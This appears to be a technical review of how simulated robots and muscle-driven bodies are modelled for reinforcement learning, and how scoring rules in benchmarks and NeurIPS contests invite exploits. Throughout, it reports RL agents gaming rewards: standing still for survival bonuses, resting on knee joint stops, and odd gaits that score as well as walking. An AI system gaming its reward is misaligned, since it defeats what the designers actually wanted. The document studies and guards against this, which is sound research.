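The armature in the table represents the spinning part of the motor, the rotor. A rotor is small, but it turns much faster than the joint. With a gear ratio of N, the rotor has to accelerate N times as fast as the joint, which takes N times the torque at the motor. Since the gears multiply torque by N on the way to the joint, the rotor's resistance at the joint is larger by another factor of N. The effective inertia is therefore

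J_joint = N² × J_rotor

mjlab works this out for a motor in the G1. The rotor's inertia is 0.0000489 kg m² and the overall gear ratio is about 14.3. The square of the ratio is 205, so the rotor contributes 0.0100 kg m² at the joint. Moving parts of the gearbox add less than 2 per cent, which brings the total to 0.0102. Someone who forgot to square the ratio would enter 0.0007 instead, and nothing about that number looks obviously wrong. mjlab's own documentation has a discrepancy of this kind, because a different example on the same page gives the G1's hip joints an armature of 0.0015, about a seventh of the calculated value. It may be a placeholder to illustrate the syntax.

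An error of this size can change what a robot can do. In the Go2 file, the lower leg has an inertia of about 0.0063 kg m² around the knee, which is less than the 0.01 that the armature adds. If the thigh stays still, the full torque of 24 N m accelerates the knee at about 1,470 radians per second squared. Without the armature, the acceleration would be about 3,800, or 2.6 times as high. An agent trained on a model without armature could flick its feet forward far faster than the real motors allow, even if every mass, joint range and torque limit was correct. Armature also makes joints easier to simulate stably, so leaving it out weakens the protection against physics exploits.

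Model builders used to have to calculate the armature themselves, but since version 3.7.0, released in April 2026, MuJoCo can do this automatically by multiplying the motor's own inertia by the square of the gear ratio.

### Torque without a speed limit

Power is torque multiplied by speed, so a torque limit doesn't limit power unless something also limits speed. Suppose a simulated knee can produce 200 N m at any speed. At 30 radians per second, a little under five turns a second, it delivers 6,000 watts, or about eight horsepower, and at twice that speed it delivers twice the power. A reward for running speed encourages an agent to use torque at these high speeds, and Gym's control cost doesn't discourage it, because the penalty for a given command is the same whether the joint is still or spinning.

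Real electric motors weaken as they speed up. A turning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply, as Google DeepMind's *MuJoCo DC Motor Model* explains, and what remains drives the current:

τ = (K/R)(v − Kω)

where v is the supply voltage, R the electrical resistance and K a constant of the motor. Torque is highest at standstill and falls in a straight line to zero at the motor's top speed. If the knee had 200 N m at standstill and a top speed of 30 radians per second, its power would peak halfway, at 100 N m and 15 radians per second. That is 1,500 watts, a quarter of what the fixed limit permits at 30, and at 30 the realistic motor has no torque left at all.

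Simulation software can already model how a motor's available torque falls with speed, but researchers have to choose to use it. mjlab offers a motor model with a straight-line torque-speed curve. Its worked example for the G1 lists a top speed of 32 radians per second for the hip motor, but builds the joint with a simpler motor model that has no setting for top speed. The simulated hip could in principle produce its full 88 N m at 32 radians per second, or 2.8 kilowatts. The position controller makes this less likely. With the example's gains, a target 1 radian ahead of the joint produces 40 N m at standstill and nothing at 15.7 radians per second, so a policy would need a target more than 4 radians ahead to get full torque at top speed. Low gains can therefore partly substitute for a speed limit, as long as the policy can't set such distant targets.

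mjlab computes its realistic motor outside the physics engine, and the documentation warns that such motors may be less numerically stable, especially with high damping. Removing a model exploit this way could therefore make a physics exploit more likely. MuJoCo 3.7.0 added its own DC motor, which should help because the engine can account for the motor's speed dependence directly. However, existing model files don't switch to the new motor automatically, and the Go2 file still has a fixed torque limit.

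### Heat, batteries and gears

A fixed limit also applies equally to brief and sustained effort. According to Google DeepMind, a motor can typically take five to ten times its continuous current for a short time before the current itself becomes a problem. Torque is roughly proportional to current, so a motor's peak torque is also much higher than its continuous torque. If the limit is set at peak torque, an agent can use that torque for the whole episode, which would overheat a real motor. If it is set at continuous torque, the simulated robot can't make jumps that the real one can.

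MuJoCo's new motor model can track temperature, but this only partly solves the problem. Copper's resistance rises by about 0.39 per cent per degree, so a motor that warms by 50 degrees loses about 16 per cent of its standstill torque at a given voltage. Real motor controllers also cut the current as the motor approaches its maximum temperature, but MuJoCo does not model this cutback. An agent that ran its motors far too hot would therefore lose some strength but would not be forced to slow down.

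These equations also leave out the shared battery. Each motor has its own voltage, so twelve motors can draw full power at once without the supply sagging. Ordinary gearboxes lose 10 to 30 per cent of the torque, and a modeller has to subtract this loss by hand. They also have backlash, a small angle through which the motor turns before the joint follows. MuJoCo can simulate backlash by splitting one joint into two, but the Go2 file uses single joints. Backlash probably matters less for speed than for precision. A policy that balances through tiny, rapid corrections might work well in simulation but fail on a robot whose gears absorb them.

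### HumanoidBench's modified robot

Benchmark designers often alter the models they import. The main robot in *HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) combines the body of Unitree's H1, a full-size humanoid, with two Shadow Hands, which are dexterous robotic hands. The body is adapted from Unitree's model file, and the Shadow Hand model in Menagerie has a grade of A.

They then removed the hands' forearms, which they considered cumbersome, to give the robot more human proportions. They acknowledge that the result is "not currently a realistic model" and expect future robots to have slimmer hands. The forearm of a real Shadow Hand houses the motors that move the fingers, so the simulated robot has finger strength without the motors that supply it, and its arms carry less weight than they would on a real H1 with the same hands. Menagerie's grade doesn't apply to the altered hand.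 Because nobody has built this combination, researchers can't test on hardware whether a policy depends on an ability the robot shouldn't have.

This is unlikely to create a large exploit in walking, because the fingers do little. The hands affect learning more obviously, since they increase the number of commands in each action from 19 to 61 and the number of joint readings in each observation from 51 to 151. Sferrazza and colleagues found that the algorithms failed to ignore this irrelevant information, which made even walking slow to learn. A low score on a HumanoidBench walking task may therefore reflect the hands more than the legs. The benchmark also provides the H1 without hands, which is much closer to an existing robot and better for studying locomotion alone.

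Sferrazza and colleagues chose the H1 partly because agents learned faster with it than with Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics that they also implemented. They attribute the difference to Digit's passive joints, which its motors move indirectly through linkages. This is a sensible reason to prefer the H1 in a benchmark for algorithms, but designers who choose bodies this way will tend to leave out the robots with the most awkward mechanics.

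HumanoidBench normally uses position control, with 50 commands a second. It also supports torque control, but Sferrazza and colleagues found that position control was more stable and worked at a lower command rate.

### Evidence from real robots

The best evidence for Menagerie's models comes from policies that work on real robots. *MuJoCo Playground* uses the models directly to train Go1 policies that follow speed commands, stand on the front or hind legs, and get up after a fall. All of these worked on the real robot without further training, including on grass and concrete. Walking policies for the G1 and two other humanoids also transferred. A policy that depended on impossible motor power would probably have failed these tests, so the results are good evidence that these particular policies didn't rely on a serious model exploit. The Go1 and G1 both have a B in the table above, which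 suggests that a model can be useful even if some of its values are wrong.

The tests don't show how much the robot models contributed to the walking results. The developers also randomized the simulated dynamics during training so that a policy couldn't rely on one exact set of parameters, and they describe the results in words and videos without comparing them against a cruder model. They still had to deal with reward exploits despite using a realistic body. They remark that reinforcement learning often produces irregular, unexpected behaviour, so they want training to be fast enough for people to revise the reward repeatedly.

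No controlled study appears to show that Menagerie's models reduce exploitation, or to measure how a torque-speed curve, a heat limit or a shared battery changes the gaits agents learn. The closest result is Abdolhosseini's experiment with scaled torque limits, which varied only that parameter and used characters with no real counterparts.

Researchers could test this directly by training policies with the same algorithm and reward on two versions of the Go2 model, one with a fixed torque limit and one with the measured torque-speed curve of its motors, and then running both policies on the real robot. An easier test, which requires no new training, would be to record the torque and speed of every joint while an existing policy runs and count how often the pair falls outside what the real motor can deliver.

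## Muscle actuation and the cost of effort

Unlike a motor with a fixed torque limit, a muscle produces less force the faster it shortens, and it can't switch on or off instantly. Simulated muscles therefore limit some violent motion, whatever the reward. But a body with 80 muscles can make the same movement in countless ways, many of them wasteful, so designers usually add a penalty for effort, which agents can also exploit.

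### Force, length and speed

Most muscle simulations use what biomechanics researchers call a Hill-type model. The force of one muscle is

F = F_max · (a · f_active(l) · f_velocity(v) + f_passive(l))

F_max is the greatest force the muscle can actively produce at constant length, and a is its activation, from 0 to 1. The factor f_active depends on the muscle's length l, peaking at 1 at one length and falling at shorter or longer lengths. The factor f_velocity is 1 when the length is constant, falls to 0 at the muscle's top shortening speed, and rises above 1 when the muscle lengthens. The last term, f_passive, is the elastic resistance of a stretched muscle, which is present even when the muscle is inactive. Muscles can only pull, so each joint needs at least two, on opposite sides. A muscle's torque at the joint is its force times its leverage, or moment arm.

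Suppose a muscle has an F_max of 1,000 N, a top shortening speed of 1 metre per second and a moment arm of 5 cm. It is fully active and at its optimal length, and the passive term is negligible. Let f_velocity be (1 − s)², where s is the shortening speed as a fraction of the top speed. Real muscles follow a somewhat different curve of the same general shape.

| Shortening speed | Joint speed | Force | Torque | Power | Power of a motor fixed at 50 N m |
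|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 0 rad/s | 1,000 N | 50 N m | 0 W | 0 W |
| 0.25 m/s | 5 rad/s | 563 N | 28 N m | 141 W | 250 W |
| 0.5 m/s | 10 rad/s | 250 N | 12.5 N m | 125 W | 500 W |
| 0.75 m/s | 15 rad/s | 63 N | 3 N m | 47 W | 750 W |
| 1 m/s | 20 rad/s | 0 N | 0 N m | 0 W | 1,000 W |

At half its top speed, the muscle has lost three quarters of its force. Its power never exceeds about 148 watts, whereas the motor's power keeps rising with speed. An agent rewarded for running fast therefore gains much less from swinging its legs rapidly when muscles drive them than when motors do. The curve also helps damp sudden movements. If a joint jerks in one direction, the muscle on the opposite side stretches and, if active, pulls back harder before the policy can react.

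### The delay between excitation and activation

A policy doesn't set the activation directly. It sets an excitation u, which stands for the nerve signal, and the activation follows with a delay:

da/dt = (u − a)/τ

In MuJoCo, the time constant τ has a default base value of 0.01 seconds when activation is rising and 0.04 seconds when it is falling, and τ varies with the current activation. With these defaults, a muscle at rest takes about 33 milliseconds to reach 90 per cent activation, and a fully active one takes about 94 milliseconds to fall to 10 per cent.

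Gym's Hopper, by comparison, can reverse its full torque every 8 milliseconds. Suppose a policy tried the same with two equal muscles on opposite sides of a joint, one fully active and the other at rest. Eight milliseconds after the policy swapped their excitations, the first muscle would still be at about 70 per cent activation and the second at only 56, so the net pull on the joint would still be in the original direction. Swapping repeatedly at that rate would mostly keep both muscles tense. This delay should block exploits that depend on very rapid reversals, such as vibrating a foot against the ground.

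These limits are only as accurate as the model's parameters. When a user doesn't know a muscle's strength, MuJoCo estimates it from the joint acceleration that a unit of force would cause, on the grounds that larger muscles tend to move heavier parts of the body. MuJoCo's documentation says that the range of lengths over which each muscle works is often unknown, although it matters more than the exact shape of the curves. The documentation discourages people "from believing too strongly in their models". Setting F_max too high would make a model exploit possible, just as an oversized motor does.

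### MyoSuite's leg model

*MyoSuite* (Caggiano, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presented a collection of muscle-driven bodies and tasks that run in MuJoCo. It had 204 tasks, counting variations, but its three bodies were a finger, an elbow and a hand, so none of the tasks involved walking. The documentation now also lists a leg model, MyoLeg, and a walking task.

Caggiano and colleagues converted their models from OpenSim, the standard software in biomechanics, to MuJoCo and compared the two versions. Muscle forces differed by 2.2 per cent of the peak force for the elbow and 4.1 per cent for the hand, and the MuJoCo versions ran 70 to 4,000 times faster. The small differences in force show that the conversion was accurate for the elbow and hand, but the comparison didn't cover the legs. It is also weaker evidence about living people because, as Caggiano and colleagues acknowledge, the underlying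 measurements are sparse and come from cadavers.

*Natural and Robust Walking using Reinforcement Learning without Demonstrations* (Schumacher, Geijtenbeek and colleagues, 2023) trains MyoLeg to walk. The model has 80 muscles and 20 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). The toes of each foot move as a single piece, the pelvis and torso form one rigid block, and there are no arms. The model therefore can't balance the motion of its legs by swinging arms or twisting its trunk, as people do.

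The tendons in MuJoCo's muscle model can't stretch. Real tendons store energy when they stretch and return it when they recoil, so OpenSim's *Millard 2012 Muscle Models* places an elastic tendon in series with the muscle. MuJoCo's developers left elasticity out because it requires extra assumptions and tends to make simulations unstable. According to *MyoChallenge 2025* (2026), which describes a competition built on MyoSuite, MyoSuite's tendons are still infinitely stiff.

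Rigid tendons probably make physics exploits less likely, since a badly simulated spring is an obvious way to add energy to the simulation by mistake. But they also mean that MyoLeg's muscles must do some of the work that human tendons do by storing and returning elastic energy. The most energy-efficient gait for the model may therefore differ from the most efficient human gait, which matters if a designer rewards efficiency.

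### Effort and metabolic energy

The usual measure of effort is the mean squared activation,

E = (1/TM) Σ a²

where the sum runs over all M muscles and T time steps. Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MSK-Bench*, a benchmark for full-body muscle control, use exactly this formula.

The effort cost mainly penalises co-contraction, in which muscles on opposite sides of a joint tense at the same time. If the two muscles are equally strong, activations of 0.1 and 0 produce the same torque as activations of 0.6 and 0.5, because the opposing pulls mostly cancel, but the sum of squares rises from 0.01 to 0.61. Co-contraction can be useful, since people do it to steady a joint, but without a cost, training doesn't discourage it when it is unnecessary. Schumacher and colleagues report that an earlier version of their method produced robust running, even in a simulated ostrich with 120 muscles, but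 with a lot of co-contraction and excessively bent joints, which the muscle model alone didn't prevent.

Metabolic energy is a more physical measure of effort. Muscles convert metabolic energy into force (Tsianos and Loeb, 2024, *Physiology and Computational Principles of Muscle Force Generation*), and a metabolic model estimates how much energy they use. Such models typically sum the heat active muscles give off and the mechanical work they do. Dividing the energy by the distance travelled, and usually by body weight, gives the cost of transport.

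The two measures can favour different gaits. Mean squared activation counts a small muscle in the foot as heavily as a large one in the thigh, while a metabolic model assigns greater energy use to the large muscle. Squaring also favours sharing the load, since it penalizes two muscles at half activation half as much as one at full activation. A metabolic model may not favour sharing, and it has the drawback of needing many more physiological parameters. Tsianos and Loeb describe realistic models of muscle physiology as still under development.

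### How the weight changes the best gait

Designers usually subtract effort from the task reward, so that each step earns the task reward minus w times the effort E. The weight w affects which behaviour earns the most. The task reward that Schumacher and colleagues use for walking is 1 at or above a target speed of 1.2 metres per second and exp(−(v − 1.2)²) at any lower speed v, so standing still earns 0.24. As an example with invented effort values, standing takes 0.005, an economical walk takes 0.02 and a stiff walk with tense legs takes 0.10. Both walks reach the target speed.

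| Weight w | Economical walk | Stiff walk | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.60 | −1.00 | 0.14 |
| 60 | −0.20 | −5.00 | −0.06 |

When the effort penalty has a weight of 0.1, the stiff walk's reward is within 1 per cent of the economical walk's, so the agent can practically ignore the penalty. At a weight of 60, standing still scores higher than either walk. All three rewards are negative at that weight, so if a fall ends the episode, the agent would score even higher by falling immediately.

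At a weight of 20, the economical walk is still clearly the best policy, but an agent that has only discovered the stiff walk can improve its return by stopping. Agents seem likely to find stiff gaits first, so they may stop walking before they learn to walk economically. The same can happen in this example at any weight between about 8 and 51.

### An effort weight that adapts during training

Schumacher and colleagues found that an effort penalty strong enough to produce efficient walking late in training made performance collapse when they applied it from the start. They therefore started the penalty's weight at zero and adjusted it after every episode.

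The algorithm keeps a running average of the task return, which excludes the effort cost. If the average has been above a threshold for some time, the effort weight rises by a small increment, and if the average drops below the threshold, the weight falls. When the average has only recently risen above the threshold, the weight stays the same and the increment shrinks for later adjustments. The agent also learns from stored experience, so the algorithm recalculates the effort cost of each reused time step with the current weight.

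The designer still has to choose the threshold, but this is easier than choosing the weight because it means deciding how well the agent must walk before saving effort starts to matter. The weight also adapted to each body, rising more slowly and levelling off at a lower value for the more complex ones.

Their full effort cost uses the cube of the activation rather than its mean square, and adds penalties for abrupt changes in excitation and for the number of active muscles. They also capped every excitation at 0.5.

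Rewarding low effort created a new exploit. Some agents bent the knee far past straight and let the joint's mechanical stop hold the leg up, because the stop can carry weight without muscle activity. This is a model exploit, since a simulated knee can't be injured. The team added a "pain" penalty for torque against the joint limits and for ground forces above 1.2 times body weight. Both parts vanish when the gait is close to normal.

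Ou and colleagues used language models to adjust the reward weights for an algorithm called DepRL, with a fixed limit on the total weight. Policies trained with fixed weights stayed up for 417 steps with an activation of 0.477. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose the weights, activation fell to 0.388, but the policies stayed up for only 360 steps. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, activation was 0.400 and the policies stayed up for 247 steps. In both cases effort fell but task performance worsened, although these are single estimates with no measure of spread.

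### Muscles and torque motors in the same body

Wochner, Schumacher and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison of the two kinds of actuation, in *Learning with Muscles*. They fitted simulated arms and bodies with either idealised torque motors or muscles, keeping the rewards identical. The seven tasks were three kinds of reaching, hitting a ball, squatting, hopping and jumping high. They used two physics engines and three kinds of method, repeating each experiment five times for the two planning methods and eight times for reinforcement learning.

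In tasks that called for control (smooth and precise reaching, squatting and hopping), muscle-driven bodies generally needed less data than motor-driven ones and varied less between runs, and they were less sensitive to the learning algorithm's settings. In one precise-reaching test, the team drew 50 random settings, trained with each for 2 million iterations, then drew 50 more from around the best ones, and repeated this several times. By the seventh round, almost no muscle runs performed poorly, whereas only a small share of the settings worked well with motors.

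Wochner and colleagues also tested the trained policies under disturbances that were absent from training. Both arms handled an extra 1.5 kg in the hand. With a weight hanging from a cable, the motor-driven arm oscillated badly, while the muscle-driven hand circled within about 3 cm of its target. Some of this stability could come from any spring-like control, so they also tested motors with a position controller. This helped slightly in some cases, but the muscles still did better.

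Motors had the advantage in fast, forceful tasks. Motor-driven models learned the high jump much sooner and gave similar or more consistent results in ball hitting and fast reaching. In hopping, some motor-driven runs eventually reached higher rewards than the best muscle-driven run. This fits the force-velocity curve, because an idealised motor still has its full torque at take-off. It also suggests that using muscles removes an advantage motors have in tasks where a speed reward would otherwise encourage model exploits.

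That last step is an inference, since Wochner and colleagues weren't looking for exploits. They also didn't include walking or measure whether any motion looked human.

### Whether muscles lead to natural walking

People often expect a muscle-driven body to walk naturally because natural walking saves energy. Schumacher and colleagues tested this by training four bodies without any recorded human motion. Three were simulated in Hyfydy, an engine designed for biomechanical accuracy, and the fourth, MyoLeg, was simulated in MuJoCo. They scored the gaits by the share of the walking cycle in which the average simulated motion stayed within one standard deviation of human recordings. The running speeds come from a separate experiment.

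| Body | Muscles | Engine | Match with human walking | Top running speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0918 (moves in a plane) | 18 | Hyfydy | 67% | 5.4 m/s |
| H1622 | 22 | Hyfydy | 73% | 5.0 m/s |
| H2190 | 90 | Hyfydy | 50% | 6.5 m/s |
| MyoLeg | 80 | MuJoCo | 43% | 5.4 m/s |

The match is a strict measure, because a natural gait with slightly shifted joint angles can score badly. But the team used human recordings to choose the weights of the cost terms, and the figures come from the most human-like policy found for each body across ten training runs, so the 43 per cent for MyoLeg is close to a best case. MyoLeg's torso swayed from side to side, and the force under its feet lacked the two peaks per step typical of human walking.

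MyoLeg and H2190 have similar numbers of muscles, so the simulation engine may explain part of the difference between them. H2190 runs in Hyfydy, which models elastic tendons and adjusts its time step to control errors. Its time step averages about 0.00014 seconds for H2190, compared with a fixed 0.001 seconds for MyoLeg. But the two bodies also differ in how their muscles attach and how their feet touch the ground, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

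Schumacher and colleagues also tried a constant effort weight, a metabolic energy cost and a cost-of-transport reward. Some of the resulting policies used little muscle activity, but all of them moved less like people. They conjecture that reinforcement learning is flexible enough to find economical gaits that no human uses. Their best results needed the pain terms and the tuned weights as well as the muscles.

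The running experiment gives better evidence of what muscles contribute alone. The team removed the effort cost and rewarded the agent for its speed, much as HalfCheetah's reward does. Even with no ceiling on the reward, the fastest body reached 6.5 metres per second, which is well within human ability. The team didn't test a motor-driven version of the same body, which would show how much the muscles limited its speed.

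Training on human data can produce much more convincing walking. In *KINESIS*, Simos, Chiappa and Mathis (2025) trained versions of MyoLeg with 80, 86 and 290 muscles to imitate 1.8 hours of motion capture. The agent earned reward for matching the recorded positions and velocities, and an episode ended if any tracked point strayed more than 15 cm from the recording. On 108 clips that weren't in the training data, the policies succeeded 94 to 97 per cent of the time. The gait is human-like because the reward specifies a human gait, so this result can't support the claim that muscles produce one.

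Infinitely many muscle activation patterns can produce the same motion, so even perfect imitation would leave the muscle activity undetermined. Simos and colleagues therefore added an energy penalty to discourage co-contraction. They report that the resulting activity correlates well with recordings of electrical activity in human muscles (electromyography, or EMG), and better than that of earlier policies for the same leg model. Since the muscles were the same, the improvement presumably came from how they trained the policy.

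### Physiological metrics in MSK-Bench

If many activation patterns produce the same motion, success rates can't show which one a policy uses. MSK-Bench also measures how policies use the muscles. Its 22 tasks range from standing to climbing stairs, and its full-body model has 416 muscles and, unlike MyoLeg, elastic tendons. Besides success, reward and robustness, Ou and colleagues report the effort measure defined above, joint jerkiness, and the similarity between simulated muscle activity and human EMG. They compare effort and jerkiness only between successful policies that behave comparably, which is sensible because a body lying motionless would score very well on both.

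The EMG comparison rescales each muscle's activity to run from 0 to 1, shifts it in time to find the best alignment, and then computes its correlation with the human signal, so it compares only the shape of the activity. Suppose a person's muscle activity varies between 0.05 and 0.30 during a stride, while the policy's varies between 0.55 and 0.80 in the same pattern. After rescaling, the two are identical, although the policy keeps the muscle tense throughout. EMG similarity therefore can't detect steady co-contraction, and a benchmark needs the effort measure alongside it.

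Success and EMG similarity often changed by very different amounts. Ou and colleagues trained a second network to correct a policy that imitated recorded motion, and changed some of the rewards at the same time. On stairs, success rose from 0 to 100 per cent, but the EMG correlation rose only from 0.51 to 0.52. In walking, success stayed at 100 per cent, while the correlation for one hamstring muscle rose from 0.69 to 0.80. In running, success rose from 90 to 100 per cent and the correlation from 0.43 to 0.77.

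Most of the algorithms trained without human motion controlled the body poorly. Over all 22 tasks, the best two, DynSyn-SAC and DepRL, succeeded in 52 and 48 per cent of episodes. The standard algorithms SAC and PPO succeeded in 13 and 3 per cent, and neither ever succeeded at any of the six locomotion tasks. As with the hardest Control Suite tasks, low scores aren't evidence that the tasks resist exploitation.

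### Contact forces

The muscle equation doesn't model contact with the ground, so a muscle-driven body can exploit errors in the contact solver just as a motor-driven one can. A penalty on effort can even increase the advantage of exploiting these errors, because a push from the ground requires no muscle activation.

In running experiments by Schumacher and colleagues, agents often crossed their legs and knocked them together, hopping instead of running, until the team added a penalty for collisions between body parts. The team doesn't say whether the engine computed those collisions wrongly, so the agents may have been exploiting the reward rather than the simulator.

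Ou and colleagues penalised ground forces above 2.5 times body weight in MSK-Bench's corrected running policy, but the peak fell only from 6.40 to 6.07 times body weight. The high peak could reflect a hard landing or be an artefact of the contact model. The policy completed every test run and had an EMG correlation of 0.77, so neither measure would have revealed the problem.

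## Scoring rules in musculoskeletal competitions, 2017 to 2025

A public competition tests a scoring rule harder than most research does, because hundreds of teams study the rule and look for any way to raise their score. Since 2017, researchers in biomechanics and machine learning have run several such contests at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Entrants submit controllers for a simulated human body, and the organisers rank them. Muscles drive all of these bodies, so the contests also show how much can still go wrong with a score without unlimited motors.

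### Distance and ligament forces in 2017

The goal of the first contest, Learning to Run, was to travel as far as possible in 10 simulated seconds. *Learning to Run challenge* (Kidziński, Mohanty et al., 2018) describes a body with 18 muscles, simulated in OpenSim, that moved in two dimensions. Soft balls on the ground were obstacles, and the organisers randomly weakened a muscle that swings the leg forward. They had noticed that Gym's torque-driven runners often moved unnaturally, and they expected biologically accurate muscles to produce more realistic motion.

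They also wanted to discourage movements that would injure a real joint, so they subtracted a penalty for loading the ligaments:

score = X(T) − λ ∫ √L(t) dt

X(T) is the forward position of the pelvis in metres when the run ends, L(t) is the sum of the squared ligament forces at time t, and λ is 10⁻⁷. The run ended after 10 seconds or when the pelvis dropped below 0.65 metres.

This formula had no survival bonus. A model that stood still for the whole run scored 0, so the standing exploit from Gym's Hopper did not work. A model that fell kept the distance it had covered but lost the rest of its time. As in HalfCheetah, speed had no upper limit.

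The ligament penalty had almost no effect. The scoring rule integrated ligament force over the run and multiplied the result by 10⁻⁷. The strongest muscle in the model could produce 9,594 N, and if a ligament carried that much force for a full 10 seconds, the penalty would be about a centimetre. A one-metre penalty would require a constant total load of a million newtons on the ligaments, roughly the weight of 100 tonnes.

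Kidziński and colleagues acknowledge that they set λ very low because of an initial mistake, which made the penalty weaker than they had intended. With a weight of 10⁻⁴, the penalty for the same 1,000 N would have been 1 metre. The error is easy to make because λ converts newton-seconds into metres, and 10⁻⁷ doesn't look wrong until someone puts a plausible force into the formula.

The model represented ligaments as springs at the hip, knee and ankle that stiffened as the joint approached the end of its range, so they resisted extreme angles regardless of how the load on them was scored. But a ligament can also support a limb without any muscle activity, like the knee stops that Schumacher and colleagues' agents learned to lean on, and the 2017 score hardly penalized agents for relying on this support.

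### How the best runners moved

The contest attracted 442 teams, and the best score was 45.97 metres, an average of about 4.6 metres per second. The organisers' baseline reached 20.08 metres. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018) collects methods from teams whose models covered at least 15 metres, or 1.5 metres per second on average.

After the contest, Kidziński and colleagues reran the top 47 controllers on flat ground with full muscle strength and compared their joint angles with recordings of 20 people running at 4 metres per second. They averaged the gait cycles from the last 5 seconds of each run, when the gait had settled. The controllers matched the broad human pattern, in which the joints extend for roughly the first 40 per cent of the cycle as the leg pushes off, then bend to lift the foot clear of the ground.

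The simulated gait was less human in its details. The hips swung further both forward and back than people's do, the knee was too bent when the foot landed, and it reached its greatest bend at about 80 per cent of the cycle instead of 65. The organisers suggest that the hips swung further because the flat model couldn't move its legs sideways to clear the ground. That is plausible, but the broken penalty could also have contributed, because hip ligaments engage at large angles and a working penalty would have penalised wide swings more heavily. The comparison covers joint angles but not ligament forces, so it can't separate the two explanations. Rerunning one of the training methods with a larger λ would help to separate them.

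In one entrant's tests, scoring by distance favoured the better gait, but not by enough to rule out a worse one. *Run, Skeleton, Run* (Pavlov, Kolesnikov and Plis, 2018) describes the third-place entry. Because the body is symmetrical, the team doubled their training data by adding a mirror image of each recorded step. They found that without the mirrored data, training could settle on a gait in which the muscles of one leg did the work and the other leg just followed. The full method scored 38.46. The version without mirroring scored 30.90, about a fifth less, but would still have comfortably beaten the organisers' baseline.

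### Simulator accuracy and hidden tests

Pavlov and colleagues reported that OpenSim was up to three orders of magnitude slower than the fastest comparable environments. Mattias Ljungström, who came fourth in the next year's contest, reported that computing a single 0.01-second step took between 0.1 seconds and 20 minutes. OpenSim's integrator, which advances the motion, works to an accuracy that the user sets, so it probably needs many small internal steps when forces change suddenly. Violent motion would therefore take longer to compute, whereas in an engine with a fixed time step it would more likely produce errors that an agent could exploit.

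Some entrants lowered the simulator's accuracy to train faster, which could have brought back simulation errors. This gave them no advantage in the ranking, because the organisers ran the scoring simulation on their own server and accepted only muscle commands from entrants. In 2018, entrants who had trained at low accuracy switched to the competition's setting for the last part of training.

In the open stage of Learning to Run, every entry faced the same three obstacle courses, so a team could have tuned its controller to them. To guard against this in the final, the organisers had teams submit their complete programs and ran each one 10 times on unseen courses, with up to 10 obstacles instead of the 3 used in training. The top three teams' scores varied little between runs, which suggests that luck didn't decide their order.

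### Matching a requested speed in 2018

The following year's contest replaced the right lower leg with a prosthesis and let the body move in three dimensions, with 19 muscles. Kidziński, Ong and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics*, give a different scoring formula for each of its two rounds. In the first, the target was a steady 3 metres per second:

score = Σ (9 − (v − 3)²)

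where v is the pelvis's forward speed and the sum runs over up to 1,000 steps, ending early if the pelvis drops below 0.6 metres. Running too fast now cost as much as running too slowly. The choice of 9 is neat, because it equals 3² and a motionless model therefore earns exactly 0.

In the final round, the requested speed and direction changed about three times per run, starting from 1.25 metres per second. Each change altered the speed by up to 0.5 metres per second and the direction by up to 22.5 degrees. The formula became

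score = Σ (10 − (v_x − w_x)² − (v_z − w_z)² − 0.001 Σ a²)

where v_x and v_z are the two horizontal components of the pelvis's velocity, w_x and w_z are the requested ones, and the inner sum adds the squared activations of all the muscles. Kidziński and colleagues added the effort term to keep the movement as natural as possible. Neither formula contains a ligament term.

The table applies the three formulas to simple behaviours. It leaves out effort, ligament forces and the time needed to reach full speed, and it treats the requested velocity in the final round as a constant 1.25 metres per second straight ahead.

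| Behaviour over 10 s | 2017 | 2018, first round | 2018, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 8,438 |
| Walks at 1.25 m/s | 12.5 | 5,938 | 10,000 |
| Hops on one leg at 1.25 m/s | 12.5 | 5,938 | 10,000 |
| Walks at 1.25 m/s and falls after 8 s | 10 | 4,750 | 8,000 |
| Runs at 3 m/s | 30 | 9,000 | 6,938 |
| Runs at 4.6 m/s | 46 | 6,440 | −1,223 |

The final-round formula strongly discourages bursts of speed. If a broken contact threw the model forward at 50 metres per second for one step, the squared error would subtract about 2,400 points, nearly a quarter of a perfect score. The Control Suite's cap would only limit the agent's gain from the glitch.

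But the formula also brought back the survival bonus. A motionless model loses only 1.56 points per step from the constant of 10, so standing still earns 84 per cent of the maximum, more than walking perfectly for 8 seconds and then falling. Ljungström found that his agents settled into standing still, so for training he multiplied the velocity penalty by 8 and capped it at 12. This lowered the reward for standing to −2 a step and left the reward for perfect walking at 10.

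The sixth-placed team, jbr, dealt with the same problem by rescaling the reward. Its agents earned 2r − 19 when the official reward r for a step exceeded 9.5, and −1 otherwise, so standing still earned the minimum. Before this change, its agents averaged 8,355 over 100 test runs, roughly what a model that never took a step would have scored, and fell in 36 per cent of the runs. With the new reward they averaged 9,098 and fell in 21 per cent. Combining several trained networks raised the average to 9,847 and reduced the falls to 2 per cent.

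### Gaits that the score couldn't tell apart

The top ten teams in the final scored between 9,809 and 9,981 out of 10,000, but not all of their models walked like people. The winning team, Firework, found that agents trained from scratch at low speed walked sideways like a crab, bumped along or dragged a leg, and that all these gaits earned nearly the same reward.

NNAISENSE, which came second, developed two gaits. The "Dancer" set off forwards on its prosthetic leg, turned around within a few steps and walked backwards for the rest of the run. The "Jumper" hopped on its healthy leg throughout and used the prosthesis for balance. The team broke down the points each one lost:

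| Gait | Mean score | Lost to forward speed error | Lost to sideways speed error | Lost to effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dancer | 9,954.5 | 30.9 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Jumper | 9,949.0 | 32.3 | 12.9 | 5.8 |

The effort penalty was too small to make a difference. Even with all 19 muscles fully active at every step, it would total only 19 points in a run. The Dancer's 6.9 points correspond to a mean squared activation of 0.36, equivalent to keeping more than a third of its muscles fully active throughout. Halving every activation without losing accuracy would have gained it about 5 points, less than the 6.7-point standard deviation of its own score. The penalty was also slightly lower for the hopping gait than for the one that used both legs.

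In practice, the 2018 effort penalty was a tie-breaker, although it was not designed as one. It could have decided a close place, since only 3 points separated NNAISENSE from the third-placed team.

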